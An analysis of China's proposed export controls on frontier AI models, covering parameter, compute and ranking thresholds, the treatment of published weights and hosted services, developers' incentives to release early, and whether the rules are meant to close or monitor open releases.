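The parameter limit is the easiest to avoid, because developers choose how many parameters their models have. A company planning a model of 2.1 trillion parameters could build one of 1.9 trillion instead, probably with little loss of quality. A reduction that small would not bring the models Alibaba announced in September, which have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, under the limit. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the limit.

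A developer can stay below 10^26 operations by training more efficiently. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, which is below the limit. Over time, stronger models would fall below the same limit. The ministry says it will keep adjusting the catalogue and remove technologies that are no longer advanced. Those removals would loosen the controls on old models, but the ministry would have to lower the limit to keep up with more efficient new ones.

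Rankings are harder for either side to predict. Ranking organisations use different tests and often disagree, and a place in one narrow category could be enough to require a licence. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, says the draft uses the model's rank at the time of export. A model ranked ninth on Monday might need a licence but no longer need one on Friday, after two competitors have released better models.

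The proposal may also affect whether companies offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before it published the weights, which gave people time to test and rank it. A company that publishes a smaller model's weights on the first day could argue that the model has no rank yet. Officials might not accept this argument, especially if the company has advertised its own test results.

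### Whether posting weights is an export

Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Mondaq's July 2025 guide, *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, describes the usual licensing procedure. The company applies to the provincial commerce department before it signs a contract, officials review the technology, and the company applies for the actual licence after signing. This procedure does not suit a developer who posts weights on a website, because there is no contract and nobody knows who will download them.

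The ministry nevertheless seems to regard posting weights as an export. It promises "automatic licences" for companies that open-source restricted AI technology, which they would need only if they were exporting something. The new registration form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. An open licence arguably meets one of the registration conditions too, because it authorises people abroad to use Chinese technology.

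The ministry proposes to exempt AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or similar means. A developer would need a licence to publish the weights of a restricted model, but someone who later sent those weights from Shanghai to Paris would not. Moonshot has published K3's weights, but it would still need a licence to export any checkpoints and training code it has kept private. It is unclear how much a developer could change a public model before the result counted as new technology.

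The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or an API (an interface for other programs) | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
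| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | Export, with a licence required |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |

According to JT&N, the difference is whether the customer receives only answers or a model it can run itself. Handing over the weights counts as an export even if the Chinese company keeps all its intellectual property. The American government had taken the opposite view of hosted models in June, when it stopped foreigners from using Fable 5. China's approach lets foreign competitors collect a restricted model's answers for distillation, but it also protects Chinese companies' income from overseas customers.

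### The incentive to publish early

If a company publishes weights before the controls take effect, those weights stay outside the catalogue permanently. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to release models that exceed the limits sooner. The American order on Fable 5 took effect the day it was issued, but China's ministries announced their plan at least a month before the controls would take effect.

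A developer's incentive to publish early depends on how likely it thinks officials are to refuse a licence later. Suppose a finished model is worth 100 to its developer if published, but only 90 if rushed out with faults. If the chance of refusal is p, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, so rushing is better only if p is above 10%. A developer that trusts the promise of automatic licences does better to finish the model first. One that plans to keep its weights private gains nothing by hurrying.

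A month's notice helps only the few companies with a model that is almost ready. They also have to register first, so the ministry learns what they are about to release and officials can object informally.

The best-known early release was DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster and at lower cost. DeepSeek open-sourced it on 20 October, four days after the announcement. Colville thinks it might have needed a licence under the draft, because techniques for running a model faster are on the list and DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The software was probably due for release anyway, since it was ready within four days, but DeepSeek may have released it early to avoid the new rule.

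### How companies responded

On 22 October, an account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open-source releases and licensed technology for use abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration can therefore be completed within a few days. But two successful cases from an official source don't show how many other companies registered, or whether officials discouraged any of them from publishing.

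The proposal alone also cannot explain why a company keeps a model's weights private. Chinese developers give up revenue when they publish weights, and have published them partly to gain users and trust abroad. A company that already has both may prefer to sell access. Meta moved towards closed models without a Chinese export rule to prompt it. The draft adds a small incentive to keep weights private, since a company can sell access to foreigners without a licence but would need at least an automatic licence to publish the weights.

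Safety decisions are similarly hard to interpret. A developer that weakens a model's hacking abilities before publishing it, or withholds a model it considers too dangerous, may be trying to prevent attacks. It may also want to avoid being covered by the entries on malicious code and software flaws, or to avoid American sanctions.

The published draft cannot explain anything a company did before 16 October, but earlier private discussions might. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* relays reports that regulators were discussing controls on frontier models with leading AI companies in July. Later releases should provide better evidence. If developers begin to build models just under 2 trillion parameters, the draft is a likely reason. Commercial motives are more likely if developers also keep smaller, lower-ranked models private. Records of how long automatic licences take would also help, because the rule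 is unlikely to be why a company keeps its weights private if it can get a licence in a day.

### Closing the models, or gaining the power to

*大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, reports that the announcement led to speculation abroad that China was about to restrict exports of its models. The speculation has some basis, because the draft would require an official decision before each major open release, and Alibaba's plans suggest that the largest models will soon be well above the parameter limit. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, raises the concern that Indian companies using Chinese models could face uncertainty over future releases and commercial rights.

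The Hong Kong commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (HK01, 2026) argues instead that China is protecting its strategic assets and gaining bargaining power to match American controls on chips. Colville also thinks the immediate purpose is to monitor open releases, not obstruct them, since open-source AI is part of the leadership's strategy. This reading fits the draft better, because a government that wanted to close its models would have little reason to offer automatic licences for publishing them.

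Colville warns that the Commerce Ministry could use the new licensing system to delay or block open releases. In 2025 the ministry disrupted the world's supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, by processing ordinary export licences slowly. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, which would be a minor delay for a model that took months to train, but Chinese law has no established procedure for automatic licensing of technology.

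Experience with the existing catalogue suggests that officials may use such a power selectively, leaving most companies alone until the government has a reason to stop a particular one. The 2020 entry on recommendation algorithms is so broad that it could apply to many ordinary internet companies. Mondaq's 2025 guide reports that few had applied for a licence, and that a company's prominence or the international situation might affect how officials treat it.

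Officials would have the least room to be lenient with models that are very good at cyberattacks. The promise of automatic licences covers only restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. If officials decided that a general-purpose model met the draft's description of AI for writing malicious code, its developer could not get a licence to publish it. The developer could try to remove the model's ability to write such code before release, but users might restore it with further training. If the developer had already published the weights, the technology would be in the public domain and the prohibition would no longer apply.
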